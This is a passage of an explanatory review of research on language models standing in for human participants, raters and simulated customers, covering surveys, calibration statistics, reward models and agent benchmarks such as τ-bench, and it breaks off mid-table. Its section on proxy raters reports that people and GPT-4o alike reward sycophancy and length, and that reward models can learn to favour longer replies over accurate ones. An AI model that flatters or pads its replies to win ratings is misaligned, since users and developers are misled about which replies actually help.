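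Across 22 demographic groups, the probes' predictions matched the real answers 52 to 66% better than the models' own answers did. The probes were competitive with fine-tuning and used nearly 300 times less computing power. The researchers traced the models' lower accuracy to their last step, which converts internal numbers into probabilities for the next word.

This suggests that simulated surveys are poor partly because of how models output their answers, which is encouraging because output is easy to fix. But a probe has to learn from real answers, so researchers still need to collect them. The same approach worked for predicting behavior in Jung and An's headline study, but their classifier also needed training on thousands of past tests.

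### Fine-tuning on past experiments

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and it is attractive mainly because the improvement might carry over to studies nobody has run yet. To test this, Kolluri and colleagues built SocSci210, which contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments on representative samples of Americans. They fine-tuned models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

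The table shows how far the predicted answers were from the real ones. Distance is how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, as a fraction of the scale's range. Accuracy, the measure Peng and colleagues used, is based on how close each individual prediction was to the real answer.

| Method | Distance between distributions | Accuracy for individuals |
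|---|---|---|
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 0.161 | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Random resample of the real answers | 0.125 | |

Fine-tuning Qwen reduced the distance by 26%, but the original model had done no better than spreading answers evenly over the scale. The fine-tuned model's distance was about 6% lower than that of GPT-4o given a few examples, which a researcher might otherwise use. That is still a good result for a much cheaper model on unfamiliar studies.

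Accuracy for individuals fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. To reproduce the spread of real answers, a model has to give uncommon answers some of the time, and it mostly can't predict which people would give them. Kolluri and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of answers from different people to help it distinguish between them. This raised accuracy to 74.0% but left the distance at 0.181, so the better method depends on whether the researcher wants to predict a group or a person.

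The gains were much larger when the training data included other parts of the same study. When the researchers trained Llama3-8B on three-quarters of the experimental conditions and tested it on the rest, the distance fell by up to 71%, below the distance for a random resample of the real answers. For new questions within a study, the distance fell by up to 49%.

Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the model may understand how changing the conditions affects people. It may also have learned how participants in each study usually answer. If most treatments have small effects, a program that copied the answers from the other conditions would get nearly the right distribution while predicting no effect. Their benchmarks don't include such a program, so the 71% is not evidence that the model predicts treatment effects well.

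Fine-tuning on one kind of stated opinion doesn't always help models predict another. *MindVote* (2025) tested 15 models on 3,918 polls from the social media platforms Reddit and Weibo, and models fine-tuned on traditional surveys did worse than general-purpose ones. Fine-tuning on surveys may not help models predict purchases either.

Training on choices may not generalize well to other tasks either. On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.5, higher than the base Llama model it came from but lower than the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama, which scored 16.6. Centaur did relatively well on questions where people disagree, which suggests it kept some of the variety in answers that instruction tuning removes.

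### Learning the wrong lesson from logs

Companies have far more records of ordinary sales and clicks than of experiments, so they want to train models on those records. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, warns that a model trained directly on them can learn spurious correlations because of confounding, where something else affects both the text people see and what they do.

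Suppose a shop sends half of its emails about water filters in December. Of the December emails, 80% mention gifts, compared with 20% in other months. In December, 4% of recipients buy a filter, compared with 1% in other months, whether or not the email mentions gifts. Emails that mention gifts have a purchase rate of 3.4% (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1%), compared with 1.6% for the others. A model trained on these records would predict that mentioning gifts roughly doubles sales, although mentioning them has no effect.

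The pattern helps predict an email's sales if the shop keeps writing emails as it always has. It becomes harmful when the shop uses the model to decide what to write and, as a result, starts mentioning gifts in July.

Loghmani's method, DeconfoundLM, removes the effect of known confounders before training. Here, the shop could subtract each month's average purchase rate, and the apparent benefit of mentioning gifts would disappear. In simulations, the method recovered causal relationships better than training that ignored confounders. But it can only remove the effect of confounders the shop has recorded. If the marketing team sends gift emails to customers it believes are loyal, and nobody records this, the model will still attribute the effect of their loyalty to the word "gift".

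Randomization also accounts for unrecorded causes, so Jung and An's model could learn from Upworthy's clicks without this problem. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), which is about choosing which AI model answers a user, proposes combining a large log with a much smaller randomized experiment. The paper notes that such experiments stay small because random assignment disrupts people's experience.

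### Why high accuracy is not enough

After these improvements, a shop might have a model whose predictions are usually close to what customers do. Hullman and colleagues explain why analyzing those predictions instead of collecting more human data can still go wrong, even when the errors are small.

Suppose 10% of homeowners and 10% of renters would buy the filter, but the model predicts 12% for homeowners and 8% for renters. If the shop has equal numbers of each, the predicted average is right. But the shop would conclude that homeowners are 50% more likely to buy, and might stop advertising to renters. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labeled 90% of cases correctly. An analysis based on those labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

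Hullman and colleagues describe two conditions that together would make it safe to substitute a model's predictions for human participants. The model must not have trained on the study's material, or on similar material to which the researcher wants to generalize. Its errors must also not affect her estimate. This second condition fails if, for example, she is comparing homeowners with renters and the errors are related to home ownership. Checking it would require the human data that the predictions were meant to replace.

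The first condition is also hard to check, because the models that imitate people best are usually commercial ones whose training data is secret. Hullman and colleagues describe a partial solution. If the shop can list every combination of price, design and cartridge life that it might sell, it can test a random selection on people and estimate the model's accuracy for the whole list. The estimate is valid even if the model has memorized some of the answers. The predictions may still be biased, but the shop would know how large the errors usually are.

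### Correcting the average with a small human sample

The shop can also keep using an inaccurate model and correct for its errors. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration, and one version of it is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. In its simplest form:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (actual − predicted) in a random human sample

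Suppose the shop has 100,000 customers and the model predicts that 30% would buy the filter if offered it. The shop offers it to 400 customers chosen at random. The model predicted that 31% of these would buy it, but 12% do. The prediction was 19 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all customers is 30% minus 19 points, or 11%. This is lower than the sample's 12% because the model predicted slightly more buying in the sample than among all customers.

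The result is unbiased however bad the model is, because any consistent error cancels out. A better model only makes the estimate more precise, and we can work out how much. Let λ be the weight the shop gives to the model's adjustment:

estimate = 12% + λ × (30% − 31%)

The formula above uses λ = 1. Let n be the size of the human sample, s the standard deviation of what people do, m the standard deviation of the predictions, and r the correlation between the two across people. If the shop has predictions for a very large number of customers, then:

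variance of the estimate = (s² − 2λrsm + λ²m²) / n

The variance is smallest when λ = rs/m, where it equals s²(1 − r²)/n. Without the model, it would be s²/n. The model can therefore reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1/(1 − r²), the same reduction the shop would get by sampling 1/(1 − r²) times as many people.

| Correlation across people (r) | Gain | What 400 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
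| 0.11 | 1% | 405 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 417 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 533 |
| 0.8 | 2.8-fold | 1,111 |

Peng and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.2 for their digital twins' survey answers, and Park and colleagues found 0.11 for paid games. At those levels, the model hardly reduces the number of people a researcher needs. A careless correction can even make the estimate less precise. If r = 0.2, λ = 1, and predictions and outcomes are equally spread, the variance is 1.6 times as large as without the model, so 400 people give only the precision that 250 would give without it.

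The formula works the same way for predictions from any source. If a simple regression on past purchases correlates with new purchases at 0.5, it will help the shop more than a language model that correlates at 0.2. A model's average error doesn't matter here, so one that predicted twice as many purchases as really happen would still be very useful if it correlated with them at 0.8.

Researchers can use the same idea to estimate treatment effects. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) study randomized experiments that have predictions for everyone but real outcomes for only some people. They derive several estimators that are unbiased even in small samples, and provide software to help researchers divide a budget between people and predictions.

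All of these methods correct the model toward whatever the human sample measures. If the shop asks its 400 customers whether they would buy the filter and 35% say yes, the methods will turn the model's 30% into an excellent estimate of how many customers say they would buy it, but that estimate will still be about three times the share who actually buy it.

### Using past experiments to correct a new one

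Sometimes the shop wants to predict the effect of a treatment it hasn't yet tried on anyone. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) of Spotify work out what must be true for this to succeed. They borrow their approach from medicine, where researchers sometimes use a quick measurement as a surrogate for an outcome that takes longer to observe.

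The shop uses past experiments, for which it has both the model's predictions and real purchases, to learn a calibration function. This function gives the average real outcome for people with a given prediction and given characteristics. Suppose customers buy 0.3 times as often as the model predicts. If the model predicts that 40% will buy with a new discount and 30% without it, the calibrated figures are 12% and 9%, so the discount's estimated effect is 3 percentage points instead of 10.

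This gives the right answer under two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that the prediction captures the treatment's whole effect on behavior, so that people with the same characteristics and the same prediction behave the same on average whether or not they received the treatment. The second, comparability, is that predictions relate to behavior in the same way in the past experiments and in the new setting.

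The Swedish vaccination trial shows how surrogacy can fail. GPT-4o predicted a larger increase from the social-impact message than from the payment, but only the payment had a detectable effect. A calibration function that turns higher predictions into higher estimates would still rank the message above the payment. Rescaling can't correct this error because the predictions don't capture the relevant difference between the message and the payment.

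The shop's calibration data might not be comparable to the new cases if the data came from kitchen gadgets and the shop is now selling insurance, or if the data came from customers years ago who had different tastes. They would also not be comparable if the shop had since changed the model or the prompt.

Randomness in the model's answers can also make the estimated effect too small. Suppose the shop uses one answer per simulated customer, and random variation between repeated answers is as large as the meaningful variation between customers. In the simplest version of the method, the estimated effect will be half its true size. Averaging ten answers per customer raises the estimate to 91% of the true size (1/(1 + 1/10)). Persson and colleagues suggest that 5 to 10 answers will often be enough. Averaging reduces only the random part of the error, so it wouldn't have helped with the Swedish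 payment.

They also let the shop test whether surrogacy holds. The shop calibrates the model on part of its past data, then checks on the rest whether the average calibrated prediction matches the average outcome, separately for people with and without the treatment. A clear mismatch means that surrogacy fails, provided the shop has estimated the calibration function well. Even if the averages match, surrogacy may not hold for the next treatment.

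Persson and colleagues tried the method on the Upworthy headlines. The model's raw outputs recovered only 39% of the real effect on readers, and a flexible calibration corrected the shortfall. Most other studies found that models exaggerate effects, so shrinking this estimate by a correction factor such as the 0.56 from survey experiments could have made it worse. The calibration's success is encouraging, but it relied on clicks from the same website. The researchers conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful, such as for treatments unlike any earlier ones.

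### Where the behavioral data has to come from

A shop can switch to a larger model or a new prompt without any records of behavior, but it needs them to find out whether the change helped. Records from a similar product might be enough, although a prompt that works for one product could fail for another.

Probes and fine-tuning need behavioral records for training. The records don't have to cover the exact case, since Jung and An's model predicted clicks on stories it had never seen. But those stories came from the same publisher as the training stories, and the gains Kolluri and colleagues found on unseen studies were for survey experiments. Until someone shows that behavioral training carries over between companies or kinds of decision, a shop should expect to need its own records, preferably from randomized tests.

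Persson and colleagues' calibration needs past experiments from a setting where people respond to the subject of the predictions in the same way as the shop's customers, which the shop can only partly check. Prediction-powered inference avoids that assumption but needs a random sample of people facing the new offer. If the model's predictions correlate with their purchases at 0.2, using them in a trial of 400 customers would improve precision as much as adding 17 customers.

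## Language models as stand-ins for human raters

Companies that build AI assistants also need to predict which replies people will prefer, because they train assistants to give those replies. They usually rely on a large collection of human ratings, which takes time and money to gather, so many developers have a language model do the rating instead. Whether this works depends on how well the model predicts people's ratings, and on whether highly rated replies turn out to be useful.

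### From a choice to a score

Suppose Maria asks an assistant which filter removes lead from tap water and gets two replies. Reply A names a certified filter in two sentences, while Reply B is a long bulleted list of filter types. She clicks the one she prefers.

A reward model is a program that learns from many such choices to give any reply a score, r, so that the replies people prefer tend to score higher. Developers usually connect scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

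P(Maria prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, the probability of choosing B is 50%. It rises to 73% if B scores one point higher and 88% if B scores two points higher. Training minimizes −ln P, where P is the probability the formula assigns to the person's actual choice. If B is one point ahead and Maria chooses it, the loss is 0.31. If she chooses A, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together.

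The developer then has the assistant write replies, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the assistant to produce higher-scoring ones. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the same pairs and choices.

A proxy rater is a language model that makes Maria's choice for her. Its prompt contains her question and both replies, often with instructions on what makes a reply good, and sometimes with a description of the person to imitate. Developers use proxy raters to label training data and to compare a new version of an assistant with the old one before releasing it.

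### A rating is partly a deed and partly a word

Maria may have told the developer that she cares most about accuracy. Her choice of reply B is behavior compared with that statement, because she picked between two real replies. But it is only a judgment compared with what happens later, such as whether she buys a filter that removes lead, because she risked nothing by choosing a reply.

People's ratings may not match their stated priorities, and the replies they rate highly may not help them, so both gaps need to be measured. A proxy rater that imitated people's ratings perfectly would avoid the first problem, but it could still give high ratings to replies that don't help them.

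### What people say they want and what they reward

PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, contains stated priorities and ratings from the same people. Participants first said how important it was to them, from 0 to 100, that an AI model be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held about six conversations each. In every conversation, up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and the participant rated each reply. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 29,347 of these replies, which came from 21 models and were rated by 1,396 people.

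Software measured 12 features of each reply. Seven were rough measures of qualities in the survey. For example, it measured safety by counting cautious phrases such as "seek professional help". The other five, including length, were not in the survey. The table shows how ratings varied with some of these features among replies to the same prompt, after allowing for which model wrote each reply.

| Feature | In the survey? | Rating points per standard deviation |
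|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.9 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.6 |
| Cautious phrases | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.1 |

Participants had given safety an average importance of about 81 out of 100, but cautious phrases made almost no difference to their ratings of replies. They may still have been sincere, because replies with more cautious phrases did not seem safer to them. Counting these phrases is therefore probably a poor way to measure safety. Longer replies did seem more factual to them, so Maria may sincerely value accuracy and choose the bulleted list because it looks more thorough.

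Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring each quality differently, using other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the reply. People who gave a quality higher priority gave higher ratings to models that others found strong on it. The link between priorities and ratings averaged 0.85 on the researchers' scale with these perceptions, and 0.00 with the text features. The link disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with a different quality, so it wasn't just a general liking for better models.

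The size of the gap between priorities and ratings therefore depends partly on how researchers measure it. That is reassuring about the raters, but training can still go wrong because a reward model receives only the text of the replies and people's choices. If longer replies seem more accurate, the model can learn to reward length instead of accuracy.

Participants who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Their relative priorities among the seven surveyed qualities did not predict that weight. A developer who wants to know how long a user's replies should be would probably do better to ask the user about length than about values.

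The figure for length comes from comparing existing replies, not from an experiment that lengthened them. Later in a conversation, when participants compared two replies from the same model, the figure fell to 1.8 points. PRISM's designers had also told the models to keep replies under 50 words, so these ratings can't show how people respond to long replies.

### How much of a rating is personal

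Some people may prefer short replies, and a reward model trained on everyone's ratings would serve them badly. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person's ratings varied, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter replies.

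Six conversations per person are too few to estimate a rater's individual preferences. Feature weights estimated separately from two halves of each person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 on average. A model that used everyone's ratings and no personal information put 65.8% of pairs of new replies in the right order. The most useful kinds of personal information each raised this by 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra pair in 770. Demographic facts lowered it by 0.55 points, while a better model of what people in general prefer raised it by 1.11 points.

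*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalized models on the people they were personalized for. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned to talk with four versions of the open model Llama, without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated a version trained on everyone's old ratings 4.3 points above the original model, and a version that had also learned from their own old ratings 5.8 points above it. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came without personalization. Participants rated a version that only had a description of them in its prompt 3.6 points below the original model, mainly because it wrote shorter replies.

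Personal taste might matter more in judging fiction than in judging answers to questions. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 readers answered a survey about their reading, then each chose one passage from each of 100 pairs of short passages. Three readers judged each pair, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.14, where 1 would be complete agreement. A reward model trained on 90 of one reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices 75.8% of the time. A model trained on majority choices predicted the majority's choice 67.7% of the time.

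The 75.8% is probably too high. Chung and colleagues scored each personal model after each of ten training rounds, on the same ten or so held-out choices, and kept the best score. A program that guessed at random would average about 74% on its best of ten independent tries. Successive versions of one model resemble each other, so the real inflation should be smaller, but it could still account for much of the personal models' lead. The majority model had about 200 test pairs in each run, so choosing its best round would have helped it far less. A simpler method without this selection was right about 62% of the time when trained on one reader's choices.

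Given only the survey answers, OpenAI's o4-mini predicted individual choices correctly 61% of the time, close to the simpler method's accuracy. Some of that accuracy may reflect what readers in general like, since the researchers didn't run the same test without the survey. They conclude that stated tastes are of limited use, partly because adding them to models trained on choices made those models less accurate. It may be fairer to conclude that neither 34 survey answers nor 90 choices reveal much about what someone will enjoy reading next.

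### How closely proxy raters match people

Kirk and colleagues also ran their experiment with GPT-4o in place of each participant. In the easier version, GPT-4o read the participant's profile and four conversations, then predicted how the participant would rank the models. It picked the participant's favorite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Always naming the most popular model would have been right 31.8% of the time, though that figure is for participants' choices among the opening replies.

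People are not fully consistent either. Participants both rated and ranked the four models, and the two methods gave the same favorite 68.8% of the time. For any two models, GPT-4o agreed with a person's ranking about 61% of the time, compared with about 78% for the person's own ratings. Participants gave their ratings and rankings in the same session, so a retest two weeks later would probably have shown less self-agreement, and therefore a lower ceiling for GPT-4o.

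Taken together, however, GPT-4o's rankings from all 1,855 trials gave nearly the same result as people's, with a correlation of 0.99. A correlation across four models is weak evidence, and GPT-4o reversed the top two, the versions with and without personal tuning. But like people, it ranked both of these above the original, and the original above the version with a description in its prompt. Mistakes that differ from person to person largely cancel out in an average, so a poor judge of individuals can still detect a large difference between two assistants.

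Mistakes in a consistent direction don't cancel out. Kirk and colleagues looked for such biases in people and in GPT-4o and found several in common. For both, an extra 100 characters of text went with about 15% higher odds that a model would rank first. Both also favored sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) to a similar degree.

The largest difference between people and GPT-4o was in how the order in which the models appeared affected the rankings. The researchers had randomized the order, so each position should have held the winner 25% of the time. The model in the last position won 28.6% of the time with people and 15.0% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o favored the first position, which won 33.8% of the time.

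A developer can deal with the order effect by showing each pair to the proxy rater twice, swapping the replies the second time. The shared biases are harder because they raise the agreement between the proxy rater and people. If Maria and GPT-4o both choose the bulleted list because it is longer, their agreement will count as a success in a comparison with human ratings.

The accuracy of proxy raters also depends on how the replies differ. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, with each pair matched for correctness and length. Standard reward models agreed with people's preferences 52.7% of the time and prompted proxy raters 53.9%, both little better than guessing. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first agreed 81.8% of the time. Standard reward models therefore seem to rely heavily on signs of quality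 such as correctness and length, although the texts contain other information that models that reason first can use.

Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and describe their prompting as relatively naive, so the best models of late 2026 may agree with people considerably more often. Even if they do, people's ratings would be no better a guide to results.

### When a good rating does not mean a good result

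A person's rating can be a weak predictor of what they do even a few minutes later. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had 30 people rate AI-written summaries for a given audience and then edit them to suit it. The correlation between a summary's rating and how much of its meaning remained after editing was 0.37, so ratings accounted for about 14% of the variation. Editing is an imperfect measure of quality, since a tired participant may leave a bad summary alone. Still, the correlation was this low even though the same person rated and edited the same text, and developers usually hope that ratings will predict much more distant results.

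One such result for software developers is the time a task takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated a cut of 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

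The developers themselves recorded how long each task took, but they couldn't tell from those times how long a task would have taken the other way. Random assignment provided the comparison that was missing from their overall impression of having worked faster. Someone who rates an assistant's reply is in a similar position, because she doesn't find out what would have happened if she had followed the other reply.

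The slowdown is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before (with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable because 30 to 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The true speedup is probably larger.

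The 2025 trial is therefore evidence that experienced people can misjudge whether a tool is helping them, even after weeks of using it, not that AI slows developers down now. It doesn't measure how often raters choose the wrong reply, because the developers weren't comparing replies. Time is also only one of the results that matter. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to measure how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked, because people with AI may take on different tasks. That distinction is sensible, but the survey still relies on self-reports.

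### Scores that do not predict what users do

Most developers already have human labels showing how often their proxy rater agrees with people. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a company can't use these labels to determine which changes are safe to release without a live test. It needs to know instead whether past changes that raised the proxy rater's score also improved what users did.

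His own test uses the Upworthy headlines. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and he compared the difference in ratings with the difference in clicks for 183 headline changes. After he corrected for noise in both measurements, the ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in clicks. GPT-4o-mini was not asked to predict clicks, and proxy raters can do better when they are. In Jung and An's study, Claude Opus 5.5 picked the more popular of two headlines 72% of the time. But a company that scores replies for clarity, hoping for more satisfied customers, is also relying on ratings of clarity to track a different outcome.

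Schultzberg also shows how a small inconsistency in a proxy rater can reverse a result. Suppose the old version of a support assistant gives good replies 63% of the time and the new version 65%. The proxy rater correctly passes 90% of good replies and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones, so the old version scores 58.55% (0.9 × 63% + 0.05 × 37%). If the proxy rater passes only 87% of the new version's good replies, perhaps because the wording is unfamiliar, the new version scores 58.3%. The 2-point improvement then looks like a 0.25-point decline. Testing more replies would make the company more confident in the wrong answer. The company could find the problem by having people label samples from both versions.

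Even when a proxy rater predicts behavior well, many changes still need a live test. In another of his examples, the proxy rater's scores account for 60% of the variation in what users do, and the company accepts a 10% risk of a wrong decision. It could then release 14% of changes and drop 6% on the scores alone, but would still need to test the other 80% live. It should also run live tests on a few randomly chosen changes that it would otherwise release on the scores alone, because without them it can't notice if high scores stop leading to better results.

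A score from a fixed set of questions can also mislead because real users respond to what an assistant tells them. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that such tests measure something different from a live comparison, in which each version of the assistant affects what its users ask next. The two methods can favor different models even with unlimited data.

### Combining the two gaps

Suppose raters pick the more useful of two replies 65% of the time, and a proxy rater agrees with them 80% of the time. Both figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured both for the same task. The proxy rater picks the more useful reply when it agrees with a rater who is right, or disagrees with one who is wrong:

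0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.59

So it is right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. With the 61% agreement that GPT-4o reached in PRISM-X, it would be right 53% of the time. Even with perfect agreement, it would be right only 65% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the proxy rater is as likely to agree with people when they are wrong as when they are right. The table shows what happens without that assumption. In every row, the raters are right 65% of the time and overall agreement is 80%.

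| Agreement when raters are right | Agreement when raters are wrong | Proxy rater picks the more useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 100% | 45% |
| 80% | 80% | 59% |
| 100% | 43% | 85% |

In the first row, the proxy rater makes all of the raters' mistakes and some of its own, so it is less accurate than a coin flip. The biases that GPT-4o shared with the PRISM participants move a proxy toward this case. In the last row, the proxy rater is right whenever it disagrees with a person, so it is more accurate than the people it replaces. The agreement rate is the same in both rows, so a developer can't tell from that rate alone which case applies.

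A score of 59% can still be useful because a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons. If the proxy rater had a 59% chance of being right each time it compared two styles of reply, the majority of 1,000 comparisons would almost certainly favor the better style. But the 59% may be an average of very different cases. Suppose the proxy rater is right 90% of the time when replies differ in accuracy and 28% of the time when the worse reply is longer, and that half of the comparisons are of each kind. More data would then strengthen the reward model's bias toward longer replies.

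### When a proxy rater is good enough

Proxy raters should work best where someone can check the answer. A proxy rater can work through a calculation or run a program in a reply, and when it disagrees with a hurried human rater, the human is often wrong. For such replies, a developer should judge the proxy rater by how often it is correct, since training it to agree with people could make it less accurate.

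Written criteria can make other tasks nearly as easy to check. A company can specify that a support reply must give the refund deadline and promise nothing outside the refund policy. The proxy rater then only has to apply a standard that people have already set. The company still needs human labels for some replies from each version, to catch the inconsistency in Schultzberg's example. It also needs to check the criteria against results, because a reply can follow the policy and still leave the customer without a refund.

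When quality is a matter of opinion, a proxy rater is still useful for finding large differences in what a broad group of people prefer, as GPT-4o did in PRISM-X. There is much weaker evidence that it can make close comparisons, such as between Kirk and colleagues' two best models, or predict one person's taste.

A proxy rater is least suitable when a reply is meant to affect what happens afterward. The rater can check whether a reply to Maria names a certified filter. To find out whether such replies lead people to install one, the developer would have to randomly assign users different replies and ask them a few months later what filter, if any, they have installed.

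## Language models as simulated users of AI assistants

A proxy rater judges existing replies, so a developer who wants to test or train an assistant on whole conversations also needs someone to make requests, answer the assistant's questions and react to its mistakes. To save money, developers often give this role to a language model, called a user simulator.

### A customer who cannot change her mind

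*τ-bench* (2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, assistants that can look up and change records as well as talk. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each one, a language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see, such as "You are Maria Lopez, ZIP code 85004. You want to exchange your countertop water filter for the under-sink model." According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026), the simulated customer is prompted to reveal information gradually and not to make things up, and it sends a stop signal only when it has achieved its goal. Software then checks whether the shop's records match the one correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer the information they asked for.

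This makes the test easy to repeat, but it also means that the simulated Maria wants the exchange whatever the agent does. The real Maria might give up on the exchange when the agent asks for her order number a third time, or keep the filter she has after learning that the under-sink model costs $90 more, but the simulator's instructions don't allow for either.

This matters little for some tasks. Someone whose flight leaves tomorrow, for example, will probably put up with a clumsy agent. But it matters a great deal for an agent that sells things or asks for donations, because the conversation is meant to influence whether the person wants to buy or donate.

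### Comparisons with people playing the same customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the customer's instructions for all 165 tasks to 451 people in the United States. The people and 31 simulators talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, completing up to 77.8%.

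The simulated users were easier for the assistant to deal with than people were. 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. When the task was to return an air purifier, GPT-4o gave its details in full sentences and finished in 3 turns. A person with the same task took 8 turns and gave information only when the agent asked for it.

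Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people erred in the opposite direction, and the agent completed fewer tasks with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because the models were bad at following complicated instructions, not because they were more realistic. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. If a simulator was both too helpful and somewhat confused, the agent's success rate with it could therefore match its success rate with people by accident.

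The human success rate is also questionable, because it comes from the software's check. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations the software had marked as failures were successful, and that a third of those it had marked as successes were failures or only partial successes.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers understated an agent's success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately hard ones. They ran the retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each level of success, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. When Americans played the customer, the agent completed 30.8% of its attempts at the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of its attempts at those it had completed three times out of five.

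How the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the first error. An agent with a 30.8% chance of completing a task will fail it five times in a row about 16% of the time (0.692⁵), so some of the "impossible" tasks may just have been unlucky. This doesn't explain the second error. The agent's average with this simulator was 67.8%, so repeating the tasks it had completed 60% of the time should, if anything, have raised its score. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could have made a large difference.

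Averaged over the six levels, the agent's success rate was 50% with the simulator, by design, and 45.2% with Americans. Nearly all of that difference came from speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English. The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, so two companies could report scores about 9 points apart for the same product.

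*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) examined how simulated users respond to bad service. The researchers collected 4,146 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. In about a fifth of the tasks, the recommender was designed to be confusing and unhelpful. The researchers told one simulator to quit if it felt too annoyed. Two others learned from real conversations, either through examples in the prompt or through fine-tuning. These two reacted to the bad recommender more as people did, even when they had learned only from conversations with the good one. A classifier trained to recognize simulated conversations still identified nearly all of those from all three simulators. The study's main results concern realism, so they don't show whether simulation makes a recommender look better or worse than it is.

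The people in all three studies were also playing assigned roles. A participant told to return an air purifier has no reason to decide to keep it instead. The comparisons show that simulators are usually easier to deal with than people given the same task, but not how simulators differ from people who are free to lose interest.

### Real customers and real payments

Chen's study uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers who were free to lose interest. The customers were parents using a Chinese matchmaking service to look for partners for their adult children. In 793 of the conversations, the parent made a verified payment. Chen cut these conversations off at the first payment so that later messages couldn't reveal the outcome.

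For the main test, Chen took 193 conversations with buyers and 181 with non-buyers and stopped each one 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the parent's messages. Claude received a profile of the parent and the real conversation up to that point, then wrote the parent's next message. A labeling model assigned both this message and the real one to one of five stages, numbered by how close the parent seemed to buying: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The bias is the simulated stage minus the real one. For example, when one real parent wrote "Busy" (resisting) and the simulated parent asked "How much?" (considering), the bias was +3.

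Both messages follow the same real history, so the agent can't have treated the simulated parent differently from the real one. Many labeling errors should also cancel out because the same model labels both messages.

| Stage of the parent's next message | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
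| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

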